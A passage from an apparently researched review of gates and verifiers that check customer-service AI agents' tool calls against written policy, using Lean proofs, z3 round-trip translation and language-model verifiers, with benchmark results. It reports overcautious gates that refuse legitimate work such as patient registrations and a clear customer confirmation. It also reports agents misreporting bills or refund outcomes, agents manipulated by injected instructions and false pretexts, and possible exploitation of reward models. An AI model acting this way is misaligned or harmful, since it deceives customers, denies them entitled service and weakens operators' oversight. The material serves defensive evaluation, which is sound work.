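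The judge gives a less circular measure. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest of the five models, read each run and flagged it if any executed call appeared to break the written policy. The share of flagged runs fell from 9.7% to 6.5% with feedback, a statistically significant drop. But the judge also graded some of its own runs and did not have all the facts available to the gate.

Sankar and colleagues then examined the 88 runs that the judge had flagged despite the gate and feedback. These runs contained 97 flagged calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed:

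| Reason for the flag | Calls |
|---|---|
| Disagreement over a confirmation that LeanGuard had on record | 38 |
| Facts that the judge could not see | 22 |
| Order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 14 |
| Transfer to a human agent | 11 |
| Consent for an action that needs no confirmation under the Lean rules | 7 |
| Read-only calls | 3 |
| Other behaviour without a Lean rule | 2 |

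Many of the flags were mistakes by the judge. For example, LeanGuard allowed 18 roaming activations because the records showed that the customer's line was abroad, which the judge did not take into account. The written policy also does not regulate the order in which an agent handles requests.

Other flags pointed to real gaps in the Lean policies, which do not cover premature transfers to a human, the total amount of data a customer may add, or the retail requirement to collect every item before starting an exchange.

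Some confirmation records were also wrong. In the experiments, a language model stood in for a trusted confirmation screen and decided from the dialogue whether the customer had agreed. In one kind of error, the approval record left out the payment limit the customer had set, and LeanGuard then correctly applied its rule to a false record. The theorem covers whether a matching, unused confirmation exists, but not whether the conversation justified creating it.

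### Blocking attacks by blocking changes

The second test used a benchmark from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that measures how easily attackers can misuse agents. It simulates services such as Gmail and PayPal in 14 domains. In a direct attack, the user asks the agent to do something harmful. In an indirect attack, the user makes an ordinary request, but someone else has planted instructions in the material or tools the agent uses.

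LeanGuard's developers covered seven of the domains with a single policy template and reviewed descriptions of 199 tools. Every effect of a call needs a grant that names who may do what to which resource, and sensitive changes also need a fresh confirmation. In the experiments, the agents had grants to read the customer's own records and public data but none to change anything, a setup Sankar and colleagues call read-only. The figures below compare unguarded agents with agents that had LeanGuard and feedback.

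| Domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% |
| Files and commands | 22.2% → 3.0% | no direct attacks |
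| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

The success rate of indirect attacks also fell, from 22.3% to 3.8%. But an operator could probably have achieved similar results without writing any policy, by disconnecting every tool that changes a record. With LeanGuard, agents could no longer book a trip or place a trade, so they completed no ordinary travel or finance tasks. In the medical domain, LeanGuard refused even to register patients, which accounts for 992 of the 1,918 ordinary cases that agents solved only without the gate.

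The telecom results are the most encouraging, because the agents resisted attacks and completed no fewer ordinary tasks. They could do both because ordinary telecom tasks rarely require the agent to change anything. The experiment therefore does not test the harder problem of allowing a customer's legitimate payment while blocking an attacker's. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only setting overstates the protection a more permissive policy would give.

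Even this strict setting did not stop attacks that work through the agent's reply. In all 289 attacks that succeeded against guarded agents, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed a record, and in 158 it allowed no call at all. For example, agents misreported a bill, asked for a passport number on a false pretext, or gave a manipulated diagnosis. For customer-service and travel attacks judged only on the wording of the reply, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

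No check on tool calls can detect this harm, even one proved correct. An operator would also have to check the replies, as Amazon's ARc does, and compare details such as a bill amount with the customer's records.

### Repairing a refused call

LeanGuard's feedback leaves the agent to work out a correction. The feedback raised the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Sankar and colleagues also developed proof-guided repair, in which Lean itself searches for a similar call that the policy allows.

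Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units and has already spent 60. The agent proposes to spend another 70, which would bring the total to 130. If the task allows a smaller amount, Lean can repair the call by reducing it to 40. A stripped-down version of the claim and its proof looks like this:

```lean
example : ∃ x : Nat, x ≤ 70 ∧ 60 + x ≤ 100 :=
  ⟨40, by decide⟩
```

The full claim is that some set of arguments x′, from a finite list of candidates, satisfies

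EditOK(x, x′) ∧ D_P(c(x′)) = allow

Here x stands for the original arguments, and c(x′) is the same context with the new arguments. `EditOK` defines which changes preserve what the user wanted. The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove acceptable, with a proof that Lean's kernel has checked.

The budget limit alone would also allow a repair to zero, which is useless to the customer. People must order the candidates and define `EditOK` to prevent such results. The proof shows that the new call satisfies those definitions and the formal policy, but not that the customer would want it.

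The researchers replayed 1,613 refusals from τ²-bench. Incorrect argument values caused 252 of them, and Lean found a proved repair for 88 of those, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The remaining refusals needed something other than a new value, such as an earlier login or the customer's approval.

Of the 88 repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. A programmer could have written either correction by hand. The method should be more useful where several rules interact and the acceptable value is harder to find, but these results provide little evidence of that.

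The search also found these repairs only after the conversations had ended, because the running gate does not yet use it. Agents completed the task in 16 of the 22 cases where they later made the repaired call on their own, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs were sensible, although agents that correct themselves may also be better at the rest of the task. A live version should ask the customer before redirecting a refund, since someone who can't have the money sent to PayPal may prefer to keep the item.

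### Other uses of Lean with agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes the Lean-Agent Protocol for financial firms. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, would translate rules such as a cap on trades at 10% of available daily capital into Lean. Each proposed trade would become a claim to prove and would go ahead only if Lean accepted the proof. LeanGuard instead proves its engine correct in advance and then simply runs it.

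The paper proposes an architecture and a plan but reports no experiments. Its estimate of about 5 microseconds per check comes from AWS's tests of Cedar, which measured how long a Lean program took to evaluate a request. Checking a proof can take far longer, as with LeanGuard's repair proofs, which took a median of 8 milliseconds. Rashie also argues that Lean's error messages let Aristotle correct its own translations, but Lean would also accept a rule that mistranslated the cap as 20%, as long as the rule was well formed. The paper identifies translation as the system's main weakness. Its plan begins with a trial that compares Lean's verdicts with those of human compliance staff before the system blocks anything.

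*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's workflow before the agent starts. A language model labels each step with the conditions it needs and the conditions it should establish, and Lean checks that earlier steps provide everything a later step needs. In one faulty workflow, a step for verifying a software fix relied on details from an earlier step that were no longer visible to the agent.

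This proof assumes that every step works as intended, but a gate cannot rely on that assumption. The proof can show that a plan's steps are consistent with each other, but not that the agent will follow the plan. A separate check of the finished run tests for failed steps, using Lean where possible and a language model for conditions that require interpretation.

Workflows that passed the advance check outperformed those that failed by 14.8 percentage points on difficult programming tasks and 9.1 points on questions about AI papers. Each comparison used only three passing and three failing workflows, so other differences in quality may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues also reviewed all 1,460 conditions the model wrote for these workflows and found 36 errors, 34 of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting the errors did not change which workflows passed. The error rate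 was low, but the model was describing short steps in a structured plan, which is easier than interpreting a company policy.

A follow-up, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), uses the same library to reward individual steps during training. Some of those rewards still come from a language model's judgement, so even with Lean, an agent could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

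## Round-trip translation as a test of meaning

LeanGuard's proof, like the earlier ones, does not cover the translation of the policy text into a formal rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, states that a translation is correct only if the text and the formal policy agree on whether to allow each action in every situation the agent could reach.

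Nobody can directly check whether a formal policy means the same thing as the written one. A solver can compute the formal policy's decisions, but the written policy has to be interpreted first, and two careful readers may interpret it differently. A program that compares the two also has to interpret the text, so its verdict is only probable. The comparison also requires a definition of what the policy's words refer to, such as which records count as "sensitive" in a rule against sharing sensitive data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways to narrow the gap between the written and formal policies, such as showing the user a readable summary to approve, and notes that none yet comes with a formal guarantee.

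Amrollahi and colleagues sidestep the problem by comparing two formulas, which z3 can do, instead of comparing a formula with a text.

### From a rule to a formula and back

In round-trip translation, a language model translates the rule into a formula. A second call, which does not see the original rule, translates the formula back into English. A third call translates that English into a new formula, and z3 tests whether the two formulas can ever give different results. All three calls use the same prepared vocabulary, because z3 could not usefully compare formulas that had different names for the same thing.

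Take an invented airline rule: "The agent must not waive the change fee unless the customer is a gold member." Suppose the first step correctly produces "if the customer is not a gold member, the fee is not waived". The second step then describes this formula carelessly as "The agent must waive the change fee for gold members", and the third step translates that sentence. The z3 query looks like this:

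```
(declare-const gold Bool)
(declare-const waived Bool)
(define-fun original () Bool (=> (not gold) (not waived)))
(define-fun roundtrip () Bool (=> gold waived))
(assert (not (= original roundtrip)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

z3 returns `sat`, along with one of the two cases on which the formulas disagree. In one, the agent waives the fee for an ordinary customer, which the original formula forbids and the new one allows. In the other, a gold member pays the fee, which only the new formula forbids.

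When the formulas differ, a model acting as judge receives the rule, the English description and both formulas. It compares the rule with the first formula, then the first formula with the description, then the description with the second formula, and stops at the first mismatch. In this example, it should find the error in the second step. The software passes the judge's explanation to the model, which rewrites only the faulty description: "The agent must not waive the change fee for a customer who is not a gold member." The third step runs again, and z3 should now return `unsat`. If it doesn't, the software can try two more repairs.

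The original formula in this example was correct. A failed check shows that one of the three translations went wrong, but it doesn't show that the rule an operator would deploy is wrong.

### The Texas experiment

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They compared diagnosed repair with no repair, repairing a randomly chosen step, and starting again from the original rule. The table gives the share of rules whose two formulas ended up equivalent.

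| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Starting again | Diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Diagnosed repair worked best for Claude and used the fewest model calls. On the traffic rules it took 7.2 calls per repair, compared with 19.9 for starting again. But in two further runs on the wildlife rules, both methods averaged the same number of equivalent rules, so only the advantage on the traffic rules looks reliable.

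For GPT-5.2, starting again worked better than diagnosed repair on both traffic and wildlife rules because of how the model diagnosed errors. As judge, GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first step in 83% of its diagnoses of traffic rules and 97% of those of wildlife rules. Repairing the first step means redoing the other two, so diagnosed repair was in effect starting again with an added diagnosis. On wildlife rules, this took 26.4 calls per repair.

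The instruction to check the steps in order explains most of this habit. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to consider all three steps together, it identified the first as faulty in only 9% of traffic cases and 16% of wildlife cases. They did not rerun the repairs with this prompt, but they did rerun them with Claude as the judge and GPT-5.2 still doing the translations and repairs. Equivalence rose to 90.7% on traffic and 94.7% on wildlife, at 7.9 and 6.1 calls per repair. Claude's diagnoses were still imperfect, since a human reader who examined 11 failed rules agreed with Claude about the faulty step in 7.

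None of the repair methods could fix 26 of the rules. Some needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions or a numerical limit that depended on something else. Exceptions, which are common in company policies, caused the same problem as in the gold-member rule. The description turned the exception into a positive statement, and the third step then inverted the meaning.

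### Agreement and meaning

Equivalence is useful only if it provides information about the original text. As a separate measure, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They used it to compare each statute rule with its English description in both directions, and counted the rule as having drifted if the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory.

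After diagnosed repair, rules that failed the z3 check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. For GPT-5.2 on traffic rules, 34.6% of the failing rules had drifted, compared with 13.7% of the passing rules. The gap was smallest for Claude on traffic rules, at 13.6% (just 3 of 22 rules) compared with 9.4%.

Equivalence is only weakly linked to preserved meaning, and the repairs did little to strengthen the link. Across the four combinations of model and statute, repair increased the number of translated rules with equivalent formulas from 258 to 378 out of 453, but the number that had drifted in meaning fell only from 86 to 80. Among the rules with equivalent formulas, 15.1% had drifted both before and after repair.

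Part of the reason is that Claude blamed the third step more often than the other two combined. Repairing that step changes only the second formula. This can be the right repair, because it removes a false alarm, but it leaves the operator with the same rule. The judge has also seen both formulas when it writes its explanation, so the explanation could make the second formula more like the first even if the first is wrong.

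The drift measure is crude, and the researchers note that it tends to react to shared words. They therefore had one of the paper's authors read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. The reader judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas faithful and 8 of the 11 failing ones. The other four formulas each had one detail wrong, but none seriously distorted its rule. With so few formulas, the difference between the groups could easily be chance. If the pattern holds, a company that sent every failed formula to a reviewer would mostly be sending faithful ones.

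### Two formulas with the same mistake

More seriously, a wrong rule can pass the check. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect an error that affects both formulas in the same way. If the first step drops a condition, the description and the second formula will lack it too.

This weakness follows from the design, because if the second and third steps work perfectly, the two formulas always agree, no matter how badly the first step misread the rule. The check directly tests the second and third steps, which exist only for checking. It gives evidence about the first step only because rules that are hard to translate once are often hard to translate again. The judge compares the original rule with the first formula, but only after a rule has failed.

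The gold-member rule shows how the test can miss a misread ambiguous word. "Unless" can mean that only gold members are eligible for a waiver, or that gold members always get one and nobody else does. Suppose the airline meant the first and the model's formula expressed the second, `(= waived gold)`. An accurate description of that formula would be "The agent waives the change fee for gold members and for no one else." That sentence is unambiguous, so the third step produces the same formula and z3 reports `unsat`. A gate with this rule would wrongly block an agent from charging a gold member.

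As with AutoCedar's schemas, misreadings can go unnoticed in the shared vocabulary. If it contains a yes-or-no value called `within_24_hours`, both formulas can use that name and agree even if no one has decided when the 24 hours begin. The descriptions in the Texas experiment tended to repeat such names word for word.

A model may also add something the text never stated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five language models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic. One clause required each party to return materials on request, but the translation also included permissions and obligations that were not in the clause. The prompt had asked the models to write out unstated assumptions, which probably encouraged these additions. A round trip would translate the additions into English and back, so the rule could pass with all of them intact.

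An outside test suggests that wrong rules often pass a round-trip check. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied round-trip checking to formal specifications of programming tasks. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right outputs and rejected those of every buggy program they tried. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the check accepted at least one specification for 64.6% of tasks, though the models had produced a correct one for only 39.2%. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the figures were 52.0% and 13.0%. So everything the check accepted was wrong in at least 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks where it accepted something, and in at least 75% of the LiveCodeBench ones.

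These figures do not apply directly to company policies, because the models were smaller than those in the Texas study and a specification for a programming puzzle is usually harder to write than a refund rule. But the figures do show that agreement is weak evidence of a correct translation when most first translations are wrong.

### Adding a second model

Using a different model in the third step would help little, because it would receive a description that already contained the mistake. The second model would be more useful if it translated the original sentence independently, much as Amazon's ARc has several models translate the same answer.

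How much this helps depends on how often models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

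Models show the same tendency on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. But all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. A vote is therefore a poor way to choose a translation, while any disagreement is a good reason to ask a person. Fifteen models would disagree very often, so using two or three strong models would be more practical.

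Dai and colleagues get more variety from a single model by having it write in two formal languages. Their software cuts sample translations into fragments and makes two sets of building blocks from them, chosen so that the same formula has a different structure in each. The model translates the task into each language separately, and the software accepts a result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

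With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, about 50% of the specifications accepted this way were correct, compared with 11% for round-trip checking. However, the method accepted a specification for only 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, averaged over the models, and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Using two languages made shared mistakes only somewhat rarer. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications were equivalent 21.9% of the time when written in different languages and 25.2% of the time when written in the same language.

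In one case the disagreement exposed a gap in the task description. The task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another, but the description does not mention empty words. In one language, 8 of the model's 10 translations gave "false" for an empty word, while in the other all 10 gave "true". Because the translations within each language mostly agreed, sampling more of them in only one language would have made the answer look settled.

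### Asking a person

Someone who knows the policy can contribute knowledge of what the company meant, which no model has, but reading formulas is a poor way to use that knowledge. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether formal specifications for a game of capture the flag guaranteed that the right team would win. Given three possible answers, they were correct 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, so they did well on sound ones and badly on those that allowed a loss. Putting the formulas into structured English made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored higher but were also overconfident.

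Those specifications involved movement over time and were harder than most company rules. The bias towards approval is still worrying, because a reviewer who has it will miss the rules that are too permissive.

Questionnaire translators ran into a similar problem long ago. *Bridging language barriers in developing valid health policy research tools* warns that back-translation alone is not enough and can perpetuate errors. It recommends using several independent translators and a committee that compares their versions with the original. The equivalent for a policy would be to compare the original sentence with the description, which the round trip does not require. FORGE makes this comparison, but with a language model.

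A concrete case is easier to judge than a formula, as with ToolGuard's examples. The two readings of "unless" differ only when a gold member pays the change fee, so an airline employee just has to say whether that breaks the policy.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that applies this kind of test to assertions about Java code. A model writes several formal versions of a programmer's sentence. Another call describes each version in English, and a model judge checks clause by clause whether the description omits or adds anything. If two plausible versions remain, one that holds when the code runs and one that fails, Monty finds a case that separates them and asks the programmer. For example, the sentence may use the word "positive", which some people take to include zero.

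A small model's first attempts at translating 416 sentences were correct 75.0% of the time, while 91.6% of the translations Monty returned were correct. Stronger models had less to gain. On a subset of 96 sentences, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 90.6% to 92.6%. Most of the improvement came from filtering, since Monty needed to ask the programmer a question in only 9 of the 416 tasks. A program that knew the right answer stood in for the programmer, so the experiment does not show how well people answer these questions.

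Questions can only distinguish between readings that some model has proposed. If every version treats "unless" the same way, no question about it arises. Cases from outside the translation process can help catch a misreading that every version shares. Examples include the recorded conversations that exposed NOMOS's reversed payment rule and awkward cases that staff remember.

People may still disagree about what a text implies. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two trained annotators disagreed on 19% of their labels for whether a contract clause implied, contradicted or left open a given statement. Most disputes were over whether the clause implied the statement by itself or only with an unstated assumption. A translation test can't settle such a case, so the company has to decide what its rule means and rewrite the sentence.

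### When a model misreports the solver

Translation errors can also occur when a language model tells a person what the solver found. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested this with five small open models and random logic formulas. The models reversed the result in only 4 of 240 reports under neutral prompts, but in 61% of trials when an attacker had planted misleading text beside the result. The formulas were not policies, but a customer-service agent also reads text written by strangers, so it could face the same kind of attack.

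Wang and colleagues found a related fault in how models handle real contracts. They asked models to translate a clause and a statement into logic, then classify the relation between the two as though they had run a solver. The researchers ran z3 separately on the same translations. The models often reported that the clause implied or contradicted the statement when z3 found neither. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when cases with invalid generated code are excluded.

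The models' own answers were nevertheless more accurate than z3's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored 83.0% when it classified the formulas itself and 74.5% when z3 classified them, probably because the model could make up for flaws in its own translation. An auditor who took the model's answer as evidence of what the formal rule implies could therefore be misled.

A gate still blocks the call whatever the model reports, but the agent may tell the customer that a refused refund has gone through. Huang and Deng recommend that the stated conclusion come from code rather than the model. An airline could do this by having the software send a fixed message whenever the gate refuses a call.

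## PolicyGuard and rules that depend on the conversation

A correctly translated rule is of little use if the program that applies it doesn't receive the relevant facts. Suppose an airline's agent proposes the same booking, with the same flight, passengers and credit card, in two conversations. In one, the customer has seen the full details and said yes. In the other, the customer has only asked which flights have seats. The policy allows the first booking and forbids the second, but a program that receives only the tool call must give both the same verdict. Kang and colleagues therefore argue that generated code alone is not enough. In their system, PolicyGuard, a language model reads the whole conversation before the agent changes a record.

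They also put a number on what a checker loses by ignoring the conversation. Let A be the proposed call, H the conversation and earlier lookups, and p the probability, given both, that the call complies. A checker that sees only A can do no better than a mean squared error of

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by ignoring that history. If half of all identical booking calls follow a confirmation and half do not, p is 1 or 0, so the first term is zero, the second is 0.25, and a checker that sees only the call can only guess. This is an argument for giving the checker the history, since a language model that sees only the call would also have to guess, while a program that can read the history would not.

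### What the airline's rules require

Kang and colleagues split the τ²-bench airline policy by hand into 43 requirements. They call a requirement argument-level if a program can check it from the call's arguments, with some arithmetic if necessary. It is process-level if the check also needs the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup. They found 14 argument-level requirements and 29 process-level ones, including all five on cancellation. Their labels also show what each check needs:

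| Needed for the check | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | 14 | A booking has at most five passengers |
| A database lookup | 10 | Customers may add checked bags but not remove them |
| The conversation | 15 | The agent must ask whether the customer wants travel insurance |
| A lookup and the conversation | 4 | A cancellation needs one of the four permitted grounds |

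The figure of two thirds overstates how hard the requirements are to check in code. A guard with database access can check 24 of the 43 requirements, and ToolGuard's guards have that access. Kang and colleagues estimate that these guards made 7 to 10 lookups in each conversation that called for a change.

The argument against code is based on the other 19 requirements, because customers can say the same thing in many ways. FORGE's published airline policy, for example, recognises some statements by searching messages for words on a hand-written list. It would wrongly refuse a customer who agrees using words that aren't on the list, and it might accept a message such as "yes, but what does it cost?" as consent.

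### A checklist for each tool

PolicyGuard prepares its checks once for each policy. A language model first separates the tools that change records from those that only read them, then writes a checklist for each tool that changes records. Some items name a lookup that the agent must have made. Others describe something that must have happened in the conversation, such as the customer confirming after seeing a full summary of the booking. In a second pass, a model compares the checklists with the policy and corrects them.

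When the agent proposes a change, the verifier receives the call, the conversation, the checklist and the original policy. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's answer to the insurance question. The verifier is prompted to treat the policy as the authority and the checklist as a guide.

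This arrangement makes it possible to recover from a bad translation. The researchers compared the airline checklists with the policy and found that 34 of the 43 requirements appeared exactly, 8 in part and 1 not at all. The checklists also gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of four. A Python guard with that mistake would get the fourth bag wrong every time, whereas PolicyGuard's verifier can still use the correct number from the policy, though this isn't guaranteed.

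### Results against ToolGuard

The main experiment used all 50 airline tasks, with the same model as agent and verifier. The table gives pass^4, the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts.

| Model | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard without checklist | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

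PolicyGuard did best with every model, though ToolGuard's guards could not read the conversation in this test. Nearly all of PolicyGuard's improvement came from the 24 tasks in which the agent must refuse a request. With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled all 24 correctly in every attempt, up from 18, 23 and 18. On the 26 tasks that require a change, only Claude improved, from 13 to 15. ToolGuard lowered Claude's score on those tasks from 13 to 5.

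Without the checklist, the gain over having no verifier shrinks to one task in 50 for each model. The checklist appears to account for most of the gain, but its benefit was statistically clear only for GPT 5.4.

The results were much weaker outside the airline domain. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard increased the number of consistently successful tasks by only one in retail and one in telecom, out of 114 in each. Without the checklist, the verifier reduced that number by six in retail and five in telecom.

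Two further tests show that the verifier relies on both the conversation and the policy text. When the researchers removed the conversation from the version without a checklist, the agent's success rate on airline tasks that call for a change fell from 26% to zero across 104 attempts. This is unsurprising, because the verifier cannot find a confirmation without the messages. When they instead removed the policy text and made every unmet checklist item block the call, success on these tasks fell from 44.2% to 28.8%. The policy's original wording helps the verifier recognise when an item does not apply.

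PolicyGuard's results also depend on the model it uses. Replacing the GPT 5.4 verifier with the smaller GPT 5.4-mini lowered pass^4 from 58% to 52%, the same as ToolGuard. Yu and colleagues built a similar verifier to compare with NOMOS, using a model running on local machines. With this verifier, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of airline tasks, compared with 32% with NOMOS and 20% with no verifier.

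### Turning the process into data

A program can check many process rules if the surrounding software records what happened. One such rule in NOMOS's gate, the requirement for confirmation, accounted for 61% of the gate's 226 refusals in the airline runs and 84% of its 208 refusals in retail. LeanGuard goes further and ties each confirmation to one exact action.

Required lookups are easier still to check, because the software already logs every tool call. Yet PolicyGuard is surprisingly weak at catching missing ones. On airline tasks that call for a change, the share of changes made without a required earlier lookup fell from 33.8% to 29.1% when GPT 5.4 used PolicyGuard, and from 14.7% to 4.2% when Claude did. A gate that searches the log would catch every missing lookup, provided someone had listed the lookups each tool needs.

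The agent must list the details of a change before the customer agrees to it. Yu and colleagues left this requirement out of their reference rules because they considered it impossible for a program to check, so a customer's "yes" to a vague question could satisfy the coded rule.

A confirmation screen would deal with both parts. The software would display the details of the proposed call and record whether the customer pressed "confirm", so no one would have to interpret a message. It could present the insurance offer in the same way. This requires changing the service as well as the verifier, and it suits an app better than a telephone line. If a model instead fills in the confirmation record from free text, as in LeanGuard's experiments, it still has to interpret that text during state extraction.

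Code can also interfere less with legitimate requests than a PolicyGuard-style verifier does. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this after adapting both approaches to a retail service with manipulative customers. The two reduced failures by similar amounts, 8.35 percentage points for hand-written code checks and 9.41 for the verifier.

### Time and consistency

Yu and colleagues found that simulated airline conversations took an average of 37.1 seconds with their model-based verifier, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with NOMOS. The verifier made 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while each NOMOS decision took a few microseconds. Task success did not differ significantly between the two.

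In Kang and colleagues' own measurements, the delay was smaller but still noticeable. PolicyGuard lengthened the average airline task by 40% with GPT 5.4 and by 66% with Gemini, and added only about one cent to the cost of each conversation. Using GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier removed almost all the delay but produced the lower score. Code does not always save the customer time either, because the agent tries again when a refusal doesn't explain the next step. On tasks that call for a change, ToolGuard added between 3.9 and 5.8 messages per conversation, and PolicyGuard between 1.7 and 3.8.

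Inconsistent verdicts are a more serious drawback, even though PolicyGuard's scores across all 50 tasks were quite stable from one attempt to the next. In one airline task, the Gemini verifier rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer had not replied with the single word "yes". The agent completed this task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard but in only one with it. In another task, the verifier required a formal insurance offer after the customer had already declined insurance, and the agent succeeded in two of four attempts. The conversations also differed between attempts, so the verifier may not have caused all of the variation.

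The verifier can also accept false claims from the agent or the customer. It once approved a payment because the agent falsely claimed that a gift card would cover the fare difference. The booking software rejected the payment, so no harm followed. In a separate test, the simulated customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had already approved the request. The number of refusal tasks that GPT 5.4 handled correctly in every attempt fell from 24 to 21, still better than the 18 without PolicyGuard. A program that reads the gift card balance or the supervisor's approval from company records would avoid both mistakes.

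### Following the whole workflow

A check before each change comes too late for rules about the order of earlier steps. In telecom support, the agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change and then test the connection. None of these steps changes a company record, so PolicyGuard never runs. It also cannot enforce a step required after a change, such as verifying that a bill now appears as paid.

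Kang and colleagues addressed this in August 2026 with PolicyGuide. A language model turned the policy into a graph of steps and branches, and the researchers checked the graph by hand. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier model finds every open request on the graph, moves it past the completed steps and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code stores each request's position, so the model does not have to keep track of it.

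For a booking, the graph starts with identifying the customer, continues through the flight search, payment and insurance, and ends with the final confirmation. If the agent tries to book immediately, PolicyGuide sends it back to ask for the customer's ID.

| Domain (GPT 5.4, pass^4) | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
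| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide clearly improves on PolicyGuard only in telecom, where the order of steps also matters most. By the researchers' count, 27 of 50 telecom requirements depend on the outcome of an earlier required step, compared with 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail. On 40 telecom test tasks, replacing the graph with the plain policy text lowered PolicyGuide's pass^4 from 67.5% to 35.0%. Giving the agent the graph without a separate verifier resulted in 32.5%, so both the graph and the verifier seem necessary.

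Two of the researchers wrote a separate set of telecom rules about required steps and their order. Without a verifier, 17.5% of attempts succeeded and followed all of these rules, compared with 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. However, 52 of PolicyGuide's 142 successful attempts broke at least one rule, which the benchmark's ordinary score does not reflect.

Conversations took about five and a half times as long with PolicyGuide as without it, and the verifier was comparatively expensive, at 34 to 56 cents per task. PolicyGuide is also weaker than a gate. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat changes that PolicyGuide had just blocked, all 182 repeated calls went through. If the verifier itself fails, the conversation continues. Kang and colleagues describe PolicyGuide as "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee" and warn against using it as the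 only control on high-stakes actions.

### Choosing between code, a model and a person

Code should check rules about amounts, dates, statuses and required lookups, limits such as five passengers per booking, and bans that depend on a record, such as the ban on cancelling a partly flown trip. A language model adds delay and may get the arithmetic wrong. Code also works well for confirmations and insurance offers if the software presents them and records the answer.

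A model is more useful than code when the meaning of a customer's words matters. It can judge whether an account of a family emergency fits the insurance conditions, or whether "that sounds fine" refers to the new price or only to the departure time. It can also guide a long troubleshooting conversation, where most mistakes waste time rather than money. For a payment or cancellation, the operator can run both checks and approve the action only if both pass. This reduces false approvals, but a false refusal by either check blocks the customer's request.

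A person should decide cases where the facts are in dispute and a mistake would be costly or irreversible, such as a large refund that depends on a customer's unverified story. People also have to settle what unclear rules mean, such as whether one "yes" can cover several changes, before anyone automates them. Otherwise, the program and the model may interpret the same rule differently.
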